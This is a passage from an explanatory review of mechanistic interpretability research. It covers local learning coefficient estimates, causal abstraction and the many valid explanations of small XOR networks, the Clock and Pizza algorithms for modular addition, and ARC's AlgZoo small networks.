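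### Estimates and their settings

An exact LLC is out of reach for most networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for any polynomial in two variables, and there are formulas for deep linear networks, but a language model needs an estimate. The standard method starts at the trained weights $w^*$ and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move downhill, some random noise and a pull back towards $w^*$ with strength $\gamma$. The estimate is the average rise in loss along the way, multiplied by a constant:

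$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\text{average } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\bigr).$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss on the $n$ examples, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the slope competes with the noise.

The estimate can lose the invariance that made the LLC attractive. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, work out what a perfect sampler would return if the loss were exactly quadratic:

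$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{s\mu_i}{1 + s\mu_i}, \qquad s = \frac{n\beta}{\gamma},$$

where the $\mu_i$ are the curvatures in the different directions. In the two-weight example one curvature is zero and the other equals the trace. With $s = 100$, the estimates are 0.498 at (1, 1) and 0.500 at (10, 0.1), both close to the true value. With $s = 0.1$, they are 0.08 and 0.45, and the estimator has gone back to measuring curvature. Ji and colleagues avoid this particular trap by expressing each change relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix, which makes the two points look identical. Lau and colleagues did obtain a stable estimate while rescaling a small ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude. However, they had to adjust the step size for each layer by hand, using their knowledge of the rescaling.

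Step size matters a great deal even without rescaling. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, where they could calculate the right answer. Each sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but many runs of the most widely used one, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), diverged at those step sizes. A variant that adapts the step to each weight did best, partly because it fails obviously when the step is too large. On a small language model, SGLD could return plausible but wrong values without warning.

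In practice researchers don't know the right answer, so they look for settings where small changes barely affect the estimate. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes trying many step sizes and picking one from a range over which the estimate stays constant. Like Regnault's comparison of air thermometers, this shows that the estimates are consistent but not that they are correct.

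Flatness is also hard to measure partway through training, because the weights are usually not at a minimum. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows that the usual formula gives a negative number on a slope with no curvature. An alternative uses the variance of the loss and needs no baseline, but it picks up noise from evaluating the loss on small batches. In five networks learning to read handwritten digits, that noise made up 77.5% of the measured variance at epoch 40 (after 40 passes through the data). In every run, the uncorrected measurement fell between epochs 40 and 100, whereas the measurement with the noise subtracted dipped in the middle of training and then rose.

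### Stages of training and parts of a model

Researchers mostly use LLC estimates to compare checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different moments in training, because an error that affects all the estimates alike distorts comparisons less than it distorts the individual values. Barez and colleagues report that in transformers, changes in the estimate coincide with known stages of development, from predicting common pairs of tokens to copying patterns from earlier in the text. They add that researchers have made all these matches after the fact, and that nobody has yet predicted a transition.

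The estimate can change without a change in behaviour. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) tracked a small model that learned by trial and error. The estimate jumped whenever the model moved to a new strategy, but in every run it also fell gradually during the third stage, while the strategy stayed almost the same. The paper attributes this fall to changes in how the weights represent the strategy. That explanation is plausible, and researchers who study mechanisms would want to detect such changes, but they could not tell from the estimate alone what had changed.

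Susceptibilities give more detail by replacing the single number with one for each part of the model and each piece of text. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define a susceptibility as the response of one component, such as an attention head, to a slight shift in the training data. They prove that one can calculate it without shifting the data:

$$\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\bigr).$$

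The sampler varies only the weights of component $C$. The resulting rise in the overall loss $L$ is $\phi_C$, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on predicting token $y$ after text $x$. Once each head's average is subtracted, a negative value means that changes that damage the model overall also tend to damage this prediction, which suggests that the component helps make the prediction.

Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a transformer with 3 million weights and looked for the patterns that account for most of the variation. The main pattern, shared by all heads, separated the beginnings of words from their ends. It accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. In all four training runs they examined, the next pattern picked out the five heads of the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence by finding its earlier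 occurrence and copying what came next. This is a real success for a method that uses no information about circuits, although the pattern accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. Baker and colleagues could recognise the circuit because earlier researchers had already found it by removing heads, much as Jonas and Kording recognised the chip's clock.

Later work has used the approach to catalogue more patterns. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) computed 780,000 sets of susceptibilities for a model with 14 million weights and found hundreds of clusters, including ones for sentence openings, mathematical notation and code-like syntax. The tokens in a cluster produce similar responses in the model's parts, but the clustering doesn't explain the computation behind those responses. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*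 (2026) points out that susceptibilities describe weights sampled around the current ones, not what happens when training continues.

Ji and colleagues made the most direct comparison between geometry and mechanism. They studied Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, at all 154 of its public checkpoints, on the task of closing nested brackets. They first used interventions to identify a five-stage circuit for the task, then measured the loss geometry of each of the model's 144 components (attention heads and MLPs). The usual sampler didn't work. With standard settings, it moved weights by several times their own size and changed the model's predictions, and a pull toward their original values strong enough to prevent this outweighed everything else.

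When the sampler was confined to weights that preserve the predictions, changes in a component's total curvature from one checkpoint to the next correlated moderately with changes in how much its removal affected the predictions (median rank correlation 0.51). Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of the directions that the task constrains, which is closer to the LLC, was more informative about individual components, but it did not track the growth of a circuit component that had already formed. Such measurements can be run automatically over every component and checkpoint, so they may be a good way to decide where and when to look for a mechanism. Ji and colleagues still had to intervene on a component to find out that it was keeping track of brackets.

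## A tiny network with tens of thousands of valid explanations

Interventions are also the basis of causal abstraction, one of the strictest definitions of a correct explanation that interpretability researchers use. A researcher proposes a simple model of what a network does and a mapping that specifies where in the network each step happens. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on either one has the same effect as the matching intervention on the other. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that this is what it means for any system, whether a brain or a neural network, to implement an algorithm. But more than one algorithm can meet the definition for the same network.

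### Swapping values between runs

On inputs of 0 and 1, networks A and B both compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Network B shows how the definition works.

1. *The high-level model.* This is a small program with variables that depend on each other. One program for XOR first works out OR (is at least one input on?) and AND (are both on?), then returns 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0.
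2. *The mapping.* It assigns each variable to a group of neurons and translates their activations into the variable's values. In network B, $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ can stand for OR, with activations above 0.5 counting as 1, and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ can stand for AND. An output above 0.5 also counts as 1.
3. *Matched interventions.* The researcher uses activation patching on one neuron, with a base input for the run and a second input, the source, for the replacement value. The researcher then does the same with the matching variable in the program. This pair of swaps is an interchange intervention. With base (0, 0) and source (1, 1), $h_1$ changes from 0 to 2, so the network's output is 2, which counts as 1. In the program, OR becomes 1 and AND stays 0, so the output is also 1.
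4. *The score.* Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all pairs of base $b$ and source $s$ for which the two outputs match:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{b,\,s} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{program}(b, s) = \text{network}(b, s)\bigr].$$

With $N = 4$ inputs there are 16 pairs. Network B matches the program on all 16, both for OR and for AND, so its IIA is 1. If $h_1$ stands for OR in network A, only 10 of the 16 pairs match. No other mapping of OR to A's middle layer gives a match on all 16 pairs, because both neurons in that layer are 0 on (0, 0) and on (1, 1), while OR is 0 on the first input and 1 on the second. Network A does fit a program with the single variable "are the inputs the same?", which is 1 when the two neurons are equal.

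The swapped-in activation comes from a real input because setting a neuron to zero can give misleading results. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions barely changed the preference. Their activations hardly vary from question to question, so there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular city.

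In a trained network, a variable may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, a popular method, therefore rotates the space of activations before dividing it among the variables, and learns the rotation that gives the best match. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to decide whether the objects in two pairs are the same in both pairs or different in both. Researchers could not match the expected program to groups of neurons in this network until they rotated the activation space.

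### Counting every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's criteria for a valid explanation pick out only one. They trained a network with two inputs, two middle layers of three neurons each, and one output to compute XOR. The network has only 18 connections, so they could search it exhaustively for circuits.

They tried two strategies. The first finds a circuit that still computes XOR after everything else is deleted, then assigns each of its neurons a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The second strategy starts with a program and looks for neurons that match its variables with an IIA of 1. Just two candidate programs yielded 159 perfect minimal mappings between them, with some for each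 program ("minimal" leaves out redundant versions of the same mapping).

The paper lists the explanations of another XOR network in more detail. One neuron in that network counts as "not both" if the cutoff between 0 and 1 is −0.003, but as "neither" if it is 0.321. A neuron's activation can have three or more levels while a logic gate has two, so someone has to choose where to split the levels. Likewise, $h_1$ in network B takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and could be OR or AND depending on the split. These choices multiply from neuron to neuron, which helps explain why there are so many explanations.

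Some interpretations differ only in situations that never arise. In one interpretation, the output neuron inverts a neuron $P$. In another, it is on when a neuron $Q$ is on and $P$ is off. These rules differ only when $P$ and $Q$ are both off, which no input causes. The first strategy cannot distinguish them because it uses only activations on ordinary inputs, but an intervention that switched both neurons off could.

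The second strategy, unlike the first, uses interventions, and it finds far fewer explanations. In the same network, the first strategy found 114,230 interpretations, while the second found that 4 of 56 formulas for XOR fit, in 12 mappings. The two numbers are not quite comparable, since the second search was limited to short formulas. Even 12 is an overcount, because some formulas describe the same calculation. For example, "not both, and at least one" is the same as "neither 'both' nor 'neither'" with 0 and 1 swapped in the intermediate values. Merging such pairs leaves six mappings. Some of the remaining disagreements are real. For example, either of two neurons could be where the network computes OR.

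The number of explanations rises steeply with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased each middle layer from two to five neurons, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. The larger counts for the first strategy are underestimates, because they include only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

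Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, since a network with more to do has to use its neurons more efficiently. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

### When the mapping can be anything

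These mappings were all fairly simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if a mapping may transform a layer's activations in any reversible way, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, as far as interchange interventions can show. The proof makes five assumptions:

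- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- In every layer, each possible output results from some setting of the activations.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The mapping can then work like a lookup table. Since a layer's activations identify the input, the mapping can calculate the value each of the algorithm's variables should have and store it as a separate coordinate. If a swap produces a combination of values that no input produces, the mapping can look up the algorithm's answer and translate the combination into activations that make the network give that answer. Much of the algorithm is then in the mapping instead of the network.

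Networks A and B are too simple for this trick because they break the second assumption. For example, B's middle neurons have the same activations on (1, 0) and (0, 1). Large networks usually discard less information about their inputs, and Sutter and colleagues argue that the second assumption is close to true of them in practice.

They also trained flexible mappings on real networks. In one task, a language model reads that two people found something and one of them gave it to someone, and has to name the other person as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. The flexible mapping matched this algorithm even to models with 31 million and 70 million weights, which cannot do the task, and to models with random weights. A high IIA from such a mapping is therefore not evidence that a network uses the algorithm.

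The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when they argued that, on a loose definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Many of their critics thought that requiring the right causes and effects would solve the problem. Geiger and colleagues point out that the new theorem strengthens the old argument, because it applies even when the causes and effects match.

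Restricting the mapping to rotations makes failure possible again, so the results provide some useful information. On the task with pairs of objects, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the network's third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests where the variables are easiest to find. With flexible mappings, that difference disappeared. A language model with 410 million weights began to learn the naming task about 3,000 steps into training. The IIA for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly throughout. In practice, even flexible mappings failed on an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the mappings they trained.

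But allowing only rotations assumes that networks store information in a form that rotations can separate. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained language model that breaks this assumption, although researchers have found such variables in small networks trained to repeat sequences. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may add something that the network lacks. Restricting the mappings doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. In the XOR experiments, the mappings assigned variables to neurons without any rotation, and there were still too many valid ones.

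### Is one explanation necessary?

One reply is that several explanations are acceptable as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Geiger and colleagues take a version of this view. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that can be mapped onto it, but they call an algorithm a good explanation only if it helps predict what the network will do in new situations.

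This standard rules out some of the lookup tables. When Sutter and colleagues tested their mapping for the naming task on names it had not seen in training, its IIA was low. But in their other experiments, flexible mappings worked on new inputs of the same kind, so whether a mapping fails depends largely on how different the new inputs are. For the XOR networks, prediction cannot distinguish between the explanations, because there are only four inputs and every explanation is right about all of them. The explanations might still make different predictions if the network changed. Geiger and colleagues note that people also want to predict the effects of further training, and an explanation that puts OR in the wrong neuron could well get those wrong.

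Another reply is that results on toy networks may not apply to large ones. In toy networks, the number of explanations grows with size but falls with the number of tasks. Language models are large and do many tasks, so we can't tell from these results whether they would have more explanations or fewer. Méloux and colleagues also trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

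Yavuz found more direct evidence in three language models with one to two billion weights. Each question needed two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone into a run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer (France) to the correct one. Copying 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz also tried all 4,096 subsets of each selected group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer.

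This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was relatively unsure of its answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was confident. Yavuz chose the cut-off between the two after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. Still, more than one group of neurons can have the same effect in a real language model. The experiment compared locations, not algorithms, so it is still unclear how many different algorithms would fit.

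### Stricter tests

The XOR results might also mean that the tests were too lenient. IIA compares only final outputs and ignores every neuron the explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues suggested that a stricter form of causal abstraction, which accounts for every component, could help.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, using ten simulated systems with known explanations, including a gas, a gene network and the MOS 6502 chip that Jonas and Kording had studied. They wrote deliberately wrong explanations of these systems and checked whether more than thirty ways of scoring explanations could distinguish the correct ones from the wrong ones. In six further experiments designed to expose subtle errors, IIA detected only two of the errors.

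Their own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six. It is the average mismatch over many random interventions:

$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[D\bigl(\text{program under } \nu,\;\; \tau(\text{network under } \mu)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\nu$ is an intervention on the program, $\mu$ is a matching intervention on the network, $\tau$ is the mapping and $D$ measures how far apart the results are. Some interventions also scramble the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. If those parts are irrelevant, as the explanation implies, scrambling them should change nothing. Without this step, the measure missed two of the six errors. About 30 interventions were enough to expose most wrong explanations, though detecting one that fails only on rare inputs takes proportionally more.

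The ten systems do not include the XOR networks, but we can work out part of what would happen if they did. Two neurons could each be the place where OR is computed. An explanation that picks only the first implies that scrambling the second has no effect. But the rival explanation, which picks the second, has a perfect IIA, so swapping the second neuron's activation does change the output. The same argument works in reverse, so both explanations should fail. A better one would have to give both neurons a role.

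The correct explanation left out parts of only two of the ten systems, so there is little evidence so far for the scrambling step. The measure also does not solve the problem that Sutter and colleagues found. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that it evaluates whatever mapping it is given, and that a sufficiently contrived mapping can still pass.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) proposes a stronger definition. The program and the network must agree on the effects of interventions, and each step of the program must also correspond to its own piece of the network's computation. The paper leaves open how often real examples satisfy this definition.

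All of these tests need someone to propose a program first, which is hard if nobody knows how to do the task. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the program from the system itself. They assume that the system's many variables affect each other only through a few hidden factors, and prove that these factors form a causal abstraction. To make the factors unique apart from simple relabelling, they also assume that each factor has at least one variable that influences no other factor, and at least one that no other factor influences. They call this the anchor assumption.

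This approach gets uniqueness from assumptions about the network rather than from a stricter test. Saulus and colleagues think it likely that neurons in trained networks cluster in a suitable way. But in a standard network like those trained on XOR, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, so the wiring alone gives only one factor per layer. To find finer factors, a researcher has to treat the weaker connections as absent, and the results may depend on the cutoff chosen.

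## A network that learned modular addition, and the measurements its algorithm made possible

XOR has only four possible inputs, which is one reason so many explanations fit the networks that compute it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a richer task, modular addition, in which a total that reaches some number $P$ starts again from zero, just as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113, worked out its algorithm, and used that to build new measurements of how the network had learned. Their study became the field's classic success, and other researchers have been re-examining similar networks ever since.

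### Memorising first

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest, which means it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

Grokking in these networks depended on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Without it or a similar constraint, the networks only memorised the training pairs. With enough training data, performance on seen and unseen pairs improved together.

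### The algorithm

The network places the numbers around a circle and adds by rotating.

1. *Turn each number into an angle.* The number $a$ becomes $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. The frequency $k$ is how many times the numbers from 0 to $P-1$ go around the circle. This network used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. *Add the angles.* With $u$ for the angle of $a$ and $v$ for the angle of $b$, two identities from school trigonometry do this:

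$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v,$$
$$\sin(u+v) = \sin u \cos v + \cos u \sin v.$$

3. *Score every candidate answer.* The score for $c$ is a weighted sum over the frequencies,

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

and each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

For example, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. Their cosines are −0.90 and −0.22, and their sines are 0.43 and −0.97. The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62, and the second gives 0.78. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the angle for 1. With equal weights, the scores are as follows:

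| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to get the right answer, but that answer leads the runners-up by only 0.38. Adding a second frequency increases the lead to 1.60, because the two frequencies have different runners-up.

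### Removing everything else

Nanda and colleagues found waves at the same few frequencies throughout the network. The formula for the scores explained 95% of the variance in the network's actual scores. They also removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, because these results alone would show only that the information is present.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas fitted to them | 0.00000025 |
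| Keep only the ten directions in neuron space for the sines and cosines of the key frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance. Removing any one key frequency from the scores also hurt performance substantially, while removing any other frequency did not. These results are strong evidence that the directions and key frequencies play a causal role. The improvements in the table suggest the rest of the computation is mostly noise, but they also mean the algorithm is a slightly idealised description of the network.

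### Restricted and excluded loss

Knowing which frequencies matter allowed Nanda and colleagues to ask how much of the algorithm was in place at any earlier point in training. They defined two measurements:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the parts of the scores that follow $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the key frequencies remain, along with a constant. It falls as the algorithm gets better at the task.
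- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only those parts are missing. It rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm for pairs it had memorised.

| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

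During the middle phase, the network gradually built the algorithm, but its performance didn't reveal this. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. The sum of the squared weights also changed during these phases and can be calculated without knowing the algorithm, but it doesn't show what the network is building.

The two new measurements can only be made after training, because they rely on key frequencies found in the finished network. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would happen. But the idea of two competing solutions has led to successful predictions. Barez and colleagues describe an account in which weight decay favours whichever solution achieves its results with smaller weights. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on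 too little data.

Some of the outcome may be predictable from the random starting weights. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified two-layer network in which each neuron starts with a mixture of all frequencies. They proved that the frequency with the best combination of initial size and alignment between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest and takes over the neuron. It is less settled why training on this task should lead to waves at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network's ability to add using waves does not imply that training must find that method.

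### The Clock and the Pizza

The trigonometric identities require multiplication, which attention can do. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers whose attention is fixed and can therefore only add its inputs together. The researchers concluded that these networks use a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza to distinguish it from the original, which they called the Clock.

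The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it. In the example, the average of 3 and 5 lies in the direction 205.7°. Doubling this angle gives 411.4°, which is the same as 51.4°, the position of 1. The weakness of the method is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle have an average close to the centre, where the direction is hard to read. The average of 3 and 5 is 0.62 from the centre, but that of 3 and 6 is only 0.22. The scores at each frequency therefore have an extra factor:

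$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Zhong and colleagues turned this difference into a measurement called distance irrelevance, which is near 0 if the score of the right answer depends mainly on $a-b$ and near 1 if it doesn't. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. When they varied the strength of attention, networks switched from one type to the other at a fairly sharp boundary. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and about 10% of the deeper ones passed a strict test for arranging numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve.

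Nobody had yet explained how the neurons double the angle. Zhong and colleagues had checked that they do so by trying every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, showed that the neurons approximate an integral. With $k$ now standing for the angle between neighbouring numbers,

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\left(0, \cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right)\cos(kc+2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

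Each neuron has its own angle $\phi$ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under this curve. The $2\phi$ in the formula matches the weights, in which each neuron's output angle is almost exactly twice its input angle. In Yip and colleagues' main network, the sum of the rectangles was within 3–5% of the integral on average. They could also guarantee, without trying the inputs one by one, that the error was below a bound of 48–70%, depending on the frequency. The gap between this bound and the actual error shows how much of the rectangles' placement they could not yet explain.

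They also found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in this supposed Pizza network's scores and the Pizza formula only 86%, so someone who looked only at the scores would have called it a Clock. The Clock formula fits better because the neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. Doubling the frequency moves numbers that were nearly opposite close together, so the second wave helps where the Pizza algorithm is weakest.

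### One algorithm or several?

Two papers by an overlapping group of researchers argue that the Clock and the Pizza are essentially the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of a method based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. Each remainder leaves a list of candidates, and only one number is on both lists. Frequencies can narrow down the answer in a similar way. In the table for 3 + 5, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5, so only 1 gets a positive score from both.

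In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at the values entering the neurons for a single frequency. A Clock should produce points on the edge of a circle, but in both networks the points filled a disc, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, produced a torus (the surface of a doughnut). The disc is a projection of this torus, so they treat the two shapes as members of one family.

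It is not settled whether these networks use the same algorithm. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) still lists the Clock, the Pizza and the remainder method as separate algorithms. Part of the disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm includes. McCracken and colleagues compare their method to a search procedure that programmers can implement with either a list or a queue. The networks match at that level of detail, but predicting which pairs a damaged network will get wrong requires the extra factor in the Pizza formula. Restricted and excluded loss don't depend on the answer, because they use only the frequencies in the scores, however the neurons produce them.

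Networks that share an algorithm can differ in how widely they spread it across their neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 and changed only how strongly the training signal reached each neuron in the first layer. With ordinary training, the algorithm occupied the equivalent of 154 of that layer's 256 neurons. When every neuron received an equally strong signal, it occupied 254. Rescaling could distort this measure, which uses the size of each neuron's outgoing weights, but a version that is immune to rescaling also rose, from 0.34 to 0.81 on a scale up to 1. The spread-out networks were more robust to losing neurons, while the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast.

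### Comparing networks without explaining them

The debate about the Clock and the Pizza requires descriptions of both. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without writing it down.

For each network, they make variants by altering components that do not matter for the task, so each variant should still work the same way as its original. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear transformation can turn each into the other. If both networks work the same way, the variant should be closer only about half the time. The resulting score, called congruity, is

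$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|,$$

where $s$ counts how often the variant was closer in $n$ rounds of two comparisons. It is 1 if the variant is closer half the time and 0 if it always is.

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers from each. Congruity was high between transformers built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. They then compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on the task of naming the recipient of a gift, for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although a few pairs from different families scored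 higher for unclear reasons.

This result is promising, and unlike most measurements of language models, this one has passed a test with known answers. But a researcher must still find the circuit first to know which components are safe to alter. The choice of similarity measure also affects what counts as the same. A linear transformation can flatten a torus into a disc but cannot reverse this, so congruity might separate networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put in one family.

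### What made this possible

Nanda and colleagues knew the correct output for each of the network's 12,769 possible inputs and could run the network on all of them. For most tasks people give a language model, nobody can list all the inputs, and often nobody can write down a rule for the correct output.

Nanda and colleagues also had an exact mathematical description of addition around a circle in terms of waves, so when they noticed repeating patterns in the activations, they knew which units of analysis to try. No comparable theory exists for what a model should compute when it writes a letter or decides whether to refuse a request. The network also did only one task, using five frequencies, so they could remove everything else and check whether the algorithm still worked, whereas language models use the same weights for many tasks. The researchers acknowledged that their analysis took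 a lot of manual work and that their measurements apply only to this task.

Arithmetic in language models comes closest to meeting these conditions. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B that handles addition in many contexts. It also warns that a phrase like "the addition circuit" can hide several representations that have slightly different contents but play roughly the same role. To define a restricted loss for such a model, a researcher would first have to decide which of these representations to keep.

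## Networks of 8 to 1,408 parameters: how complete an explanation can be made

Nanda and colleagues could replace most of the neurons in their modular addition network with formulas, but they had no test for when an explanation is complete. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a strict test. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks that shows how hard the test is to pass. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), and each does a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

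The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They tried hard to understand one with 432 parameters and did not succeed. They think the field has spent too much time partly understanding huge models and too little fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Language models can easily do all of the tasks these small networks do, so anyone who hopes to explain a whole language model should be able to explain the small networks too.

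### Estimates that do not use samples

For ARC, an explanation of a trained network is a mechanistic estimate of its loss or a similar quantity, such as accuracy. An estimate is mechanistic if it is derived from the network's weights and structure, without generalising from examples of its behaviour.

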